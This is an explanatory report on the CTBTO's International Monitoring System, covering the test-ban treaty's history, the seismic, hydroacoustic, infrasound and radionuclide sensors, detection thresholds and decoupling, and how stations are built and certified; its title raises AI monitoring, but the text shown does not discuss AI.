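# The CTBTO's International Monitoring System: how nuclear-test data are collected, shared and judged, and whether AI monitoring could work the same way

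## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring system

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose or location. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. The sensors record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The CTBTO shares the data with every state that has signed the treaty, and each state decides for itself whether a test took place. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, and the network operates provisionally.

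### What the treaty bans

Article I of the test-ban treaty, reprinted in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), forbids each party to carry out any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose. Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and may not help anyone else carry one out. The article sets no minimum size, so even a nuclear explosion with the force of a few tonnes of TNT breaks the treaty. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one.

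The network's sensors cannot detect the smallest nuclear explosions. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, described their limits to Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He said the network can detect an explosion anywhere on Earth with a force of at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The original aim was 1,000 tonnes. Floyd expects the threshold to keep falling, but he said the network will never register explosions with a force close to zero, because it was not designed to.

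For smaller explosions, the treaty also lets states ask one another for explanations and agree on measures to build confidence. As a last resort, they can request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the area of a suspicious event. Inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, so for now the CTBTO can only rehearse them. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing in Namibia when Floyd gave the interview.

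### Forty-four ratifications, nine of them missing

Diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, where a single member can block agreement, as India did. The Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the text to the United Nations in New York, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). On 10 September 1996, 158 states voted for the treaty and three (India, Bhutan and Libya) voted against.

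Butler's detour got the treaty adopted but could not bring it into force. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, meaning they have formally consented to be bound. The drafters named every member of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. The 44 include every state that has ever tested a nuclear weapon, so the ban could never bind some of them while leaving the others free. The requirement also gives each of the 44, including India, a veto over the whole treaty.

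The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries whose ratifications the treaty still needs. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023.

Under Article XIV, the treaty cannot enter into force until every listed state ratifies it. States that have ratified can call a conference every year to look for ways to speed up ratification, but the conference can only recommend, by consensus, "measures consistent with international law". It cannot remove a state from the list. The fourteenth such conference met in New York in 2025.

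Beyond the nine, support for the treaty is nearly universal and still growing slowly. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 187 signatories. The United Nations' formal notice, *Tonga* (2026), records that Tonga signed on 7 July 2026, which raises the count to 188. Tonga ratified the same day, bringing ratifications to 179, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026).

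Floyd told Chernenko that a state which signs the treaty commits itself to its aims even before it enters into force, so that 188 of a possible 196 states have in effect promised not to test. The record gives him some support. The CTBTO counts fewer than a dozen tests since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, against more than 2,000 in the five decades before. North Korea carried out the last one on 3 September 2017, and Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, reported that by January 2026 the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any time since 1945. The treaty cannot explain all of the decline, though, because by Lendon's dates the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty opened for signature.

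### How the network can run before the treaty does

The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it enters into force. The system needs hundreds of stations, so the signatories needed a body that could start building them early. On 19 November 1996 they adopted a separate, much shorter text that set up a Preparatory Commission. The Commission has the standing of an international organisation and can make agreements with governments. It must build the network and operate it "provisionally as necessary" until the treaty takes effect. Its staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997.

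Today "the CTBTO" usually means this Commission and its staff, because the permanent organisation described in the treaty does not exist yet. Every signatory is a member of the Commission, whether or not it has ratified the treaty, and pays towards it on a scale adapted from the United Nations' own. A member whose payment is more than a year late loses its vote. The United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, are full members, while India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed, have no seat.

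The founding text also has no expiry date. The Commission lasts until the treaty's parties have held their first conference, which they cannot do before entry into force. The drafters meant the Commission to be temporary, but because the treaty is still not in force, it has become a standing institution. By July 2026 it had certified that 307 of a planned 337 facilities met the technical specifications. The provisional arrangement lacks the political half of the treaty, which consists of the 51-member Executive Council that would hear complaints and the inspections that the Council could approve.

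### The path of a signal

The shock waves from a nuclear explosion deep underground can reach seismometers on other continents within minutes. Some of these seismometers belong to the International Monitoring System (IMS), the treaty's network of 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. Host countries own and operate the stations, while the CTBTO sets the technical requirements and coordinates the network.

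Monitoring stations send their data over the CTBTO's Global Communications Infrastructure to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, either directly or through an office in the host country. The primary seismic stations send data continuously, while the auxiliary ones send data when the IDC requests them.

At the IDC, software detects the signal in the recording and combines it with signals from other stations to estimate when and where the event happened, and how uncertain those estimates are. Human analysts then review the event for the IDC's bulletin. The IDC also applies agreed criteria to mark events that appear to have non-nuclear causes, such as earthquakes, so that member states can concentrate on the rest. If radioactive gas or dust escapes from the explosion, air-sampling stations may detect it, and the laboratories can re-examine the samples.

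The IDC in Vienna sends its results to the National Data Centres (NDCs), the offices that receive and analyse the material for member states. Besides the finished bulletin, an NDC can get the raw recordings, search the archive and ask the IDC's experts to help identify the source of a particular event. The treaty expressly allows its government to add information from its own satellites and instruments.

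The CTBTO supplies data and technical findings, but the treaty's Protocol leaves final judgement on the nature of any event to states. The IDC may report that an event has the features of an earthquake, but it does not announce that a country has carried out a nuclear test.

This makes membership easier to accept for a government with something to lose, because it can host and pay for stations without submitting to a verdict from international officials. Smaller states also benefit, because they can check a great power's accusation against the same recordings it used. When governments read the same data differently, however, nobody at the CTBTO has the authority to settle the matter.

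### Two decades of trials in Geneva

People were arguing about which nuclear tests could be detected, and by whom, decades before the network existed. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada and the first to keep all its radioactive products underground. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the tremors had been detectable no more than 400 km away, but the figure rose to 3,700 km after scientists protested. The new figure relied on one recording in Alaska, which was doubtful because many other signals of about the same size appeared on it within 24 hours. Seismologists elsewhere could hardly settle such a question without their own recordings.

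Experts from East and West met in Geneva the next year. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 land-based control posts, which was never built. It would have identified about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, but the two sides could not agree on whether that meant 20 events a year, as the Soviets estimated, or 100, as the Americans did.

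After another meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. The predecessor of the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The group had to specify a global set of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and centres to process it. These correspond closely to today's IMS, communications network and IDC.

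The group then tried out its designs. It distinguished two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as arrival time and strength; Level II was the full recording, which is vastly larger. Three worldwide trials followed:

| Trial | Date | What the participants exchanged or tested |
|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Level I data, mostly over the world weather service's telecommunications links |
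| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Level I and Level II data, with experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | A prototype of a single international data centre |

Two of the three trials ended before the treaty talks reached their decisive stage. The third, GSETT-3, began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, while the treaty was still being negotiated (Ringdal 1996). Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account. They adopted its division between stations that send data continuously and stations that send data on request. The Preparatory Commission's founding text then made the Commission responsible for GSETT-3 and for an "uninterrupted transition" to the permanent network.

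This long preparation covered only seismology, which Ringdal judged the most developed of the four monitoring technologies. He gave the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts much of the credit. Scientific cooperation did not always lead to political agreement, however. An Indian expert attended the group's first session in 1976, and the group's report on GSETT-2 listed India and Pakistan, along with the United States, the Soviet Union and China, among the countries whose experts had presented national work. Neither India nor Pakistan has signed the treaty that followed.

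### Testing returns to politics, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Russia became the first state on the list of 44 to withdraw its ratification. Its stated reason was parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. The withdrawal has had little visible effect on the monitoring network. Russia remains a signatory, and in December 2023, shortly after the withdrawal, it completed the last of the 32 IMS facilities on its territory. Floyd told Chernenko that Russia operates its stations and continues to send their data to Vienna. A state can evidently withdraw its ratification and still take part in the monitoring, at least when it sees both as in its interest.

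On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some listeners thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not clear it up. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he had given the order to the Department of War, although it is the Department of Energy that tests nuclear weapons, which it does routinely without nuclear explosions. Lendon reported that on 5 November President Vladimir Putin directed the Russian military to begin preparing for its own tests. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) expected that full American tests would lead other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

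On 17 February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave a more definite reading of "equal basis". He said it meant matching what China and Russia do, and he ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Washington accuses both countries of secret low-yield tests, including a Chinese one in June 2020, and both deny it. Yeaw gave no date and left the decision to Trump. Five weeks later Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a Senate committee that the government had not decided "how or what any testing program would look like" (*State Dept*, 2026, a Reuters report carried by Newsmax). He said that no one had discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not exclude underground ones.

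Yeaw also argued that the treaty becomes "a fig leaf" if the CTBTO cannot detect low-yield tests from which a nuclear power can still learn something. He has a point about the sensors, since Floyd himself says they are guaranteed to detect explosions worldwide only at 500 tonnes or above. But the treaty provides for on-site inspections to deal with smaller explosions, and these cannot take place until nine more states, including the United States, ratify it.

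## Choosing what to measure: four kinds of sensor and their limits

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a small fraction of a second. It shakes the ground, sends sound through water and air, and creates radioactive atoms. In the open it also gives off a flash of light and a pulse of radio waves. The treaty's drafters chose to measure four of these effects. The Protocol, which the CTBTO prints with the treaty, sets the number of stations for each:

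| Network | What it records | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, with data sent continuously | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same waves, with data sent on request | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive gases | 80 |

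The treaty's drafters did not include sensors for the flash, radio pulse or direct radiation of an explosion in space, which require satellites to detect. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical study by the US National Research Council, treats detecting these signals as a job for national systems. The United States has suitable detectors on its GPS satellites and some others. The IMS has none, so it has no dedicated way to detect a test in space. This has mattered little, because every known test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has taken place underground.

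### Seismic stations

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and efficiently produces P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path and arrive before any other seismic wave. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, producing more S-waves and more waves along the Earth's surface. S-waves shake the ground from side to side and travel about 60 per cent as fast as P-waves, so the delay between the two at a station gives the distance to the source.

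A seismometer converts ground motion into a voltage. According to the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring*, modern instruments can register movements as small as the spacing between atoms in a crystal. In practice, background noise limits what they can detect, because wind, ocean waves, traffic and industry constantly move the ground. Most stations are therefore in remote places, preferably on hard rock.

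P-waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, so stations abroad can monitor even a very large country. For explosions below a kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT), however, distant recordings are often good enough to detect an event but not to identify it. Recordings from within 1,600 km contain more detail but are harder to interpret, because the waves have travelled through the crust and upper mantle, the most irregular part of the Earth. The National Research Council found that these closer recordings had made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive in many continental areas.

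Fifty primary stations are enough because analysts need only three to estimate where an event happened. According to Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the complete network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, of any point in the continental regions. The network came close to its full sensitivity well before it was complete. In late 2007 only 38 primary stations were sending data. A map by Tormod Kværna and Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR showed that these 38 had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of body-wave magnitude 3.8 anywhere on Earth, or 3.4 across Europe, Asia and North Africa. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, measures an event's size from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and each whole unit means ten times the wave height. The remaining 12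 stations would lower the threshold by only 0.1 or 0.2 units in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean.

Greater sensitivity also creates more work. About 21 events a day worldwide exceed mb 4, and about 210 exceed mb 3. Almost all are earthquakes or industrial blasts, and lowering the detection threshold means someone has to explain more of them.

The IMS has 170 seismic stations but relies on the 50 in its primary network for detection. Data from the other 120, the auxiliary stations, only help to refine the location, depth and magnitude of events that the primary network has already detected. Many of the auxiliary stations already existed as ordinary earthquake stations. The National Research Council thought that feeding their data into the automatic system continuously would be technically simple and would improve detection. But under the treaty they provide data "upon request", and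 the host states rather than the CTBTO support them, so any change would be political. A continuous feed might also leave the IDC with more small events that nobody can identify.

### Why an array detects weaker signals

About 60 per cent of the primary stations are arrays, which are groups of 9 to 25 seismometers. At newer stations, an array covers an area three or four kilometres across. An array can detect a signal too weak for any one of its seismometers to detect alone.

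Suppose 16 sensors at a site record the same P-wave, which reaches each one at a slightly different moment. A computer shifts the 16 recordings so that the wave lines up in all of them, then adds them together. The signal in the sum is 16 times as high as in a single recording. The noise differs from one sensor to the next, so much of it cancels out, and its height grows only by the square root of 16, which is 4. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore four times as high as in a single recording.

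In general, *N* sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of *N*. An array of 9 gains a factor of 3 and an array of 25 a factor of 5, so each further improvement takes many more sensors. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, a gain of 4 lowers the detection threshold by log10(4), or 0.6 magnitude units. Kitov notes that real arrays gain less. One reason is that the recordings never match perfectly, so some of the signal is lost when they are added together.

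The time shifts that line up the recordings also show which direction the wave came from and how fast it crossed the site. Most auxiliary stations instead have a single instrument that measures motion up and down, east and west, and north and south. Such a station costs less than an array, but its estimates often have a larger margin of error.

### From magnitude to yield

A seismic station measures the height of a wave, while the argument over a suspected test is usually about its yield, the energy of the explosion in tonnes of TNT. Seismologists convert one into the other with a formula that they have fitted to past nuclear tests:

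mb = A + B × log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, and A depends mainly on how well the region's rocks transmit P-waves. B is 0.75 for most past tests above a kiloton. The National Research Council gives an A of 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, northern India and China's Lop Nor test site, where P-waves travel efficiently.

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton explosion in such a region has a magnitude of 4.45. For 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kilotons, the logarithm is −0.30, and the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.75 × 0.30, or about 4.2. Halving the yield lowers the magnitude by less than a quarter of a unit.

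The same explosion produces a weaker signal in other regions. Applying the formula to three of them gives the following:

| Region | A | mb of 1 kiloton | mb of 500 tonnes | Yield that produces mb 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan, Lop Nor, northern India | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.2 | 0.5 kilotons |
| Novaya Zemlya (Russian Arctic) | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.1 | 0.8 kilotons |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.8 | 1.7 kilotons |

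A seismologist who used the Nevada formula for an explosion at Lop Nor would overestimate its yield more than threefold. The type of hard rock around the explosion matters much less, changing the magnitude by about 0.1 units once the seismologist has corrected for the path of the waves. Explosions in water or wet clay produce much stronger signals than those in hard rock.

B also changes with burial depth. Testers buried larger explosions deeper to contain the radioactive material, and the extra depth weakened the signal, so B is 0.75 rather than 1. Below mb 4, the National Research Council sets B at 1, reasoning that nobody would bury a very small test as deep as the usual formula implies. This gives higher, more cautious estimates of yield.

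Floyd repeats the CTBTO's stated capability of 500 tonnes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, without saying what kind of rock it assumes. By the National Research Council's conversion, the network's worldwide threshold in 2007, mb 3.8, corresponds to 220 tonnes in regions that transmit waves well and 560 tonnes in regions that transmit them poorly, such as Iran. In well-covered parts of Europe and Asia with good rock, the threshold was 90 tonnes. The 500-tonne figure therefore looks cautious, since it is close to what the network could already detect in unfavourable rock in 2007.

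The network may detect much smaller explosions at some former test sites. Livermore analysts Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, whom Liang quotes, wrote in 2020 that recordings of old tests can serve as templates for new ones. With these templates, the IMS might detect underground explosions of a few tonnes or less.

Kitov estimates that the IDC's catalogue for a wide area around Lop Nor starts to miss events below about mb 4.0, well above the 3.4 that the 2007 map implied for Asia. With the Lop Nor formula, mb 4.0 corresponds to roughly 250 tonnes. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events that the IDC had located in the area between 2003 and 2025. Small events outnumber large ones in a fairly steady proportion in any such region, so a shortage of small ones shows where a catalogue has started to miss them. He thinks the IMS data contain signals from many of the missing events but that the IDC's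 standard processing does not find them. If he is right, the sensors are more sensitive than the published bulletin suggests.

Each of these thresholds depends on a chosen probability of detection. In the parts of Europe, Asia and North Africa with good rock, the primary network of 2007 had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-tonne explosion and still had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a 35-tonne one. The National Research Council points out that the chance of hiding every test falls quickly as a state conducts more of them. A state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two and a 73 per cent chance of hiding three. Nuclear powers have usually needed several tests to trust a new weapon.

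### Sound in the ocean

Eleven stations can cover all the world's oceans because the SOFAR channel, a layer of the deep sea, carries sound over very long distances with little loss. Six of the stations have hydrophones, or underwater microphones, in this channel. The other five are seismometers on islands with steep coasts. When sound in the water strikes such a coast, part of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave, called a T-phase. The IDC does not use T-phase stations to locate explosions in the water because they measure direction and arrival time much less accurately than hydrophones. Two hydrophone stations can be enough to locate an explosion.

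In most of the open ocean the network can detect an explosion of less than one tonne, and often less than 100 kg. Near coasts and in inland waters the detection threshold is around 10 tonnes, because land blocks the sound. The hydrophones do not cover the Mediterranean, so detection there relies on the seismic network.

An underwater explosion has a recognisable sound. Its gas bubble expands and contracts as it rises, which gives the signal a repeating pattern, unless the explosion is so shallow that the gas escapes at once. The signal also contains much more high-pitched sound than that of most earthquakes. Breaking Antarctic ice and undersea volcanoes can sound similar, but analysts can usually recognise them by their location.

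With so few stations, every loss leaves a large gap. In 2010 two of the six hydrophone stations were out of action, one of them destroyed by a tsunami. Shipping is another problem. Over 40 years it raised the noise in part of the frequency band by 10 to 12 decibels in the deep north-east Pacific, at least a tenfold increase in sound power.

### Sound in the air

An explosion in the atmosphere also produces infrasound, sound waves of 0.01 to 10 cycles per second, mostly too low for people to hear. They travel great distances, and groups of pressure sensors on the ground record them.

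Air carries sound much less reliably than the deep ocean does, which helps to explain why the treaty calls for 60 infrasound stations but only 11 hydroacoustic stations. With 42 infrasound stations in operation, the network could detect a 1-kiloton explosion over 80 per cent of the Earth's surface. The National Research Council expected the full 60 to raise this to between 90 and 95 per cent. Where stations are close together, as in much of the northern hemisphere, they can detect explosions of a few tens of tonnes.

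Detection also depends on the season and is best around January and July, when winds in the stratosphere are strong and steady. Locating the source is easier in spring and autumn, when sound is more likely to reach stations on several sides of it. In the early years, there were so many false alarms that the IDC at times had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing.

### Radioactive particles and gas

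Seismic and sound waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because they contain no direct evidence of what the explosive was. A large chemical explosion also pushes suddenly on the rock, water or air around it. In the United States alone, mining companies set off several blasts of around a kiloton every month. They usually fire the charges in a rapid sequence, which makes the seismic signal much weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size.

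Chemical explosives rearrange atoms into different molecules but leave the nuclei intact. A nuclear explosion splits nuclei and creates radioactive isotopes, atoms that decay at known rates. If a station collects the right isotopes in the right proportions, they show that a nuclear reaction took place.

All 80 radionuclide stations filter particles from the air and measure the gamma rays those particles emit, whose energies identify the isotopes. A CTBTO calculation found that a network of 79 stations would have an average chance of about 97 per cent of detecting debris from a 1-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere within 14 days. The chance is lowest, between 30 and 90 per cent, in a few stretches of ocean near the equator.

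Underground tests are harder to detect, because the rock may trap the particles. Xenon is more likely to get out because it is a noble gas, which hardly reacts with anything. It can escape through cracks in the rock at once or seep out over weeks or months. Forty of the stations are to have equipment that separates xenon from the air and measures four of its radioactive isotopes: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. The equipment can detect 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. At that level, one xenon atom decays in each cubic metre every one and a half to three hours.

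The diplomats who drafted the treaty planned xenon detectors for only 40 of the 80 stations because nobody had yet run such a network. They left the states to consider a plan for the rest after the treaty entered into force. The CTBTO calculated that 39 xenon stations would have an average 88 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton underground test. Equipping all 80 would raise that to nearly 97 per cent. Both figures assume that a tenth of the radioactive xenon escapes promptly, which a well-sealed test might prevent. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had installed 32 of the 40 systems.

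The National Research Council estimated that at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more would leak enough xenon to be detected off-site, even if experienced testers carried them out. Detecting xenon can therefore be strong evidence of a test, but failing to detect it does not rule one out.

The 16 laboratories re-examine samples and may also do routine analysis for stations without automatic equipment. Because they handle only some of the samples, there can be far fewer laboratories than stations.

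### Xenon from hospitals' suppliers and power stations

Nuclear power reactors release small amounts of radioactive xenon, and so do the plants that make isotopes for medical scans. Many of these plants irradiate uranium and then dissolve it to extract the product. The xenon isotopes released are the same four that a bomb produces, so finding one of them in the air does little by itself to prove that a bomb exploded.

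Analysts compare the amounts of the different isotopes instead. A bomb makes its fission products almost instantly, whereas a power reactor runs for months, so its longer-lived isotopes build up while the short-lived ones decay nearly as fast as the reactor makes them. Xenon-131m, which has a half-life of 11.9 days, therefore makes up a larger share of a reactor's xenon than of fresh xenon from an explosion. Xenon from medical isotope plants is harder to tell from a bomb's because the plants irradiate their uranium for a much shorter time, often only days.

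The proportions also change as the gas travels to the station. Xenon-133, which has a half-life of about 5 days, decays faster than xenon-131m. Once the gas has separated from the other debris, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves roughly every nine days. Analysts can use this ratio to estimate when the explosion happened if they know the original mixture. The estimate is much less certain if the gas has mixed with gas from a medical plant, or if only one isotope is still strong enough to measure.

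IDC analysts grade each radionuclide sample from 1 to 5, with 5 for the results most consistent with a nuclear explosion. In 2012, the National Research Council reported that sources such as medical-isotope reactors typically caused a few level-5 results every year, but it judged that a decade of research had made it possible to tell bomb xenon from other xenon very well. The method is weakest for a well-contained underground test, whose small leak may be no larger than an ordinary civil release. The Council therefore urged the United States to fund more research on the normal background around the world.

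Wind can also carry a plume away from every station, or may take days or weeks to bring it to one. Analysts use weather models to trace the air backwards, but this gives only a rough region of origin. Seismic data usually locate an event much more precisely, so a convincing case for an underground test combines a seismic event at a known place and time with xenon that could have come from there.

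### What decoupling does to the threshold

The yields given so far assume that the explosion is in close contact with the surrounding rock. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends weaker seismic waves into the rock, an effect known as decoupling. The largest recorded reduction, in salt, is a factor of about 70. For hard rock, the National Research Council gives factors of 20 to 40, based on small chemical explosions.

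Decoupling by a factor of 70 makes a 1-kiloton explosion look like one of about 14 tonnes. In a region with good rock, its magnitude falls from 4.45 to about 2.6, if B is 1. With the hard-rock factors, the same explosion looks like one of 25 to 50 tonnes and has a magnitude of about 2.8 to 3.1. All these values are below the IMS's general thresholds, although the network might still detect such explosions in the places it monitors most closely. For example, it can detect an ordinary 15-tonne explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

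The factor of 70 comes from a single American test, Sterling, which had a yield of only 0.38 kilotons in 1966. Multiplying 500 tonnes by 70 therefore doesn't show that a state could hide a test of 35 kilotons. The one larger test with good data took place in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It had a yield of 8 to 10 kilotons, and the cavity weakened its signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had predicted a factor of 50 to 65.

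Experts still disagree about whether the decoupled nuclear test at Azgir was hidden from seismic observers outside the Soviet Union. Kitov says it was and calls the test a success. The National Research Council reports a magnitude of 4.06 and says many stations in Europe and Asia, and as far away as Canada, recorded the explosion. It also says news reports at the time promptly identified a decoupled nuclear test. The Council's account is more convincing because it gives a measured magnitude and says where the recordings came from.

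The decoupling factor also depends on the frequency of the waves. In one calculation for a 10-kiloton explosion, it fell from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles per second. Stations close to the source can often record frequencies that high where the rock transmits seismic waves well, as it does in most of Russia and all of North Korea. Decoupling therefore hides a test less well in those regions than the low-frequency factor implies.

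A state planning a decoupled test would also have to build the cavity in secret, and it could not be sure beforehand how much the signal would shrink, especially outside salt. The seismologists who advised the National Research Council did not find it credible that the countries of most concern to Washington could carry out decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons that reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100. They thought existing monitoring would probably detect such tests, though they acknowledged that experts had argued about the question for 50 years. Kitov believes that a state could still hide about 1 kiloton from seismometers, but he warns that gas may leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. The National Research Council agrees that gas may leak. A normal explosion melts and compresses the surrounding rock, which helps to seal the gas in, but a decoupled one does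 not. Decoupling may therefore make a xenon detection more likely.

The 2012 study supports Yeaw's point that a nuclear power can learn from tests too small to detect. According to Liang's summary, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

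## Running stations on national territory

Most IMS stations are on the territory of the states whose behaviour they help to check. The CTBTO has authority over the stations, as its *Facility Agreements* explains, but the host state controls the site, the staff and the power supply.

### From coordinates to certification

An annex to the treaty's Protocol lists each station's host state and coordinates. Before installation, surveyors visit the site to measure background noise and check that there is room for the sensors, a power supply and a data link. Once installed, the station sends data to Vienna for a trial period. If it meets the technical specifications and performance criteria, the CTBTO certifies it and treats it as an operational part of the network.

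Infrasound station IS54, at the American base Palmer Station on the Antarctic Peninsula, did not finish this process until 2026, nearly three decades after diplomats had fixed its coordinates. By then the base had been part of the IMS for 20 years. According to Palmer Station's *Palmer Report* (2026), technicians installed a radionuclide sampler there in October 2005, and by August 2006 the CTBTO had certified both the sampler and an older earthquake station.

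The University of Alaska Fairbanks built IS54 and operates it, along with 21 other IMS stations. According to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026), its engineers prepared for several years. They sent about seven tonnes of equipment to the Falkland Islands, where a polar cargo ship picked it up. The installation team followed from the southern tip of Argentina in a 24-metre sailing boat. They lived on the boat during the 20 days of work and carried batteries, sensors and gravel to the sites by hand.

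IS54 is an array with four sites. According to the CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*, the team levelled the rock at each site, set up a vault for the instruments and connected hoses to reduce wind noise. Gusts change the air pressure differently at points a few metres apart, but an infrasound wave is usually long enough to reach them all at nearly the same moment. Hoses that draw air from many points to one sensor therefore average out much of the wind noise and keep most of the signal. Each site has four hubs with 24 hoses each, for a total of 384 hoses across the station.

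Power was the harder problem. The university says every IMS station must be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which allows about a week of outages a year. Fuel is hard to bring to the site, so the engineers chose solar panels and batteries and had to make the station run on half the power other IMS sites use.

IS54 began sending data in March 2026, and the CTBTO certified it on 5 October. Installation was by far the shortest stage. Preparation had taken years, and certification took about another seven months.

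### How complete the network is

The table shows the network at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's annual report. The last column, from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), shows average data availability, the share of time for which usable data from certified stations reached Vienna.

| Station type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction or negotiation | Not started | Data availability, 2024 |
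|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 95.5% (particles) |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | 7 | 13 | |

The CTBTO had also certified 14 of the 16 laboratories, five of them for noble gases as well as particles, and 26 of the 32 installed xenon systems. The certified xenon systems delivered data 87.3 per cent of the time in 2024. The certification of IS54 has since raised the number of certified stations to at least 294, and the total including laboratories to at least 308. It also completed the American share of 39 facilities, the largest of any country.

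Politics is delaying some of the missing stations. Pakistan, for example, is one of the 89 host states in the treaty but has never signed it. The CTBTO reported in 2025 that political agreements had brought progress in several countries where there had been little or none, though it didn't name them.

Data availability is a better guide than certification to whether a station is working. All 11 hydroacoustic stations counted as certified at the end of 2025, although half of one of them had sent no data since 2014. None of the networks averaged 98 per cent availability in 2024. The primary seismic network, which the IMS relies on to detect underground tests, lost as much data as if five or six of its 45 certified stations had been off all year.

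### What a facility agreement secures

Replacing a broken sensor abroad can take a long time if customs holds the new one or the visiting engineer can't get access to the site. The treaty therefore calls for a facility agreement between the CTBTO and each host state. The host agrees to test, run and maintain its stations and to send their data to Vienna, even before the treaty is in force. The agreement also covers visits by CTBTO staff, site security and how the two sides report and solve problems. It exempts the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties, which matters because the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025.

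At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these were in force. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st on 19 March 2026, when it signed an agreement for a seismic and an infrasound station at Dimbokro (CTBTO (2026)). The 51 states host about 61 per cent of all IMS facilities. An agreement can take years to enter into force after it is signed. Israel's took more than nine years, and Sri Lanka's, signed in June 2000, is still not in force.

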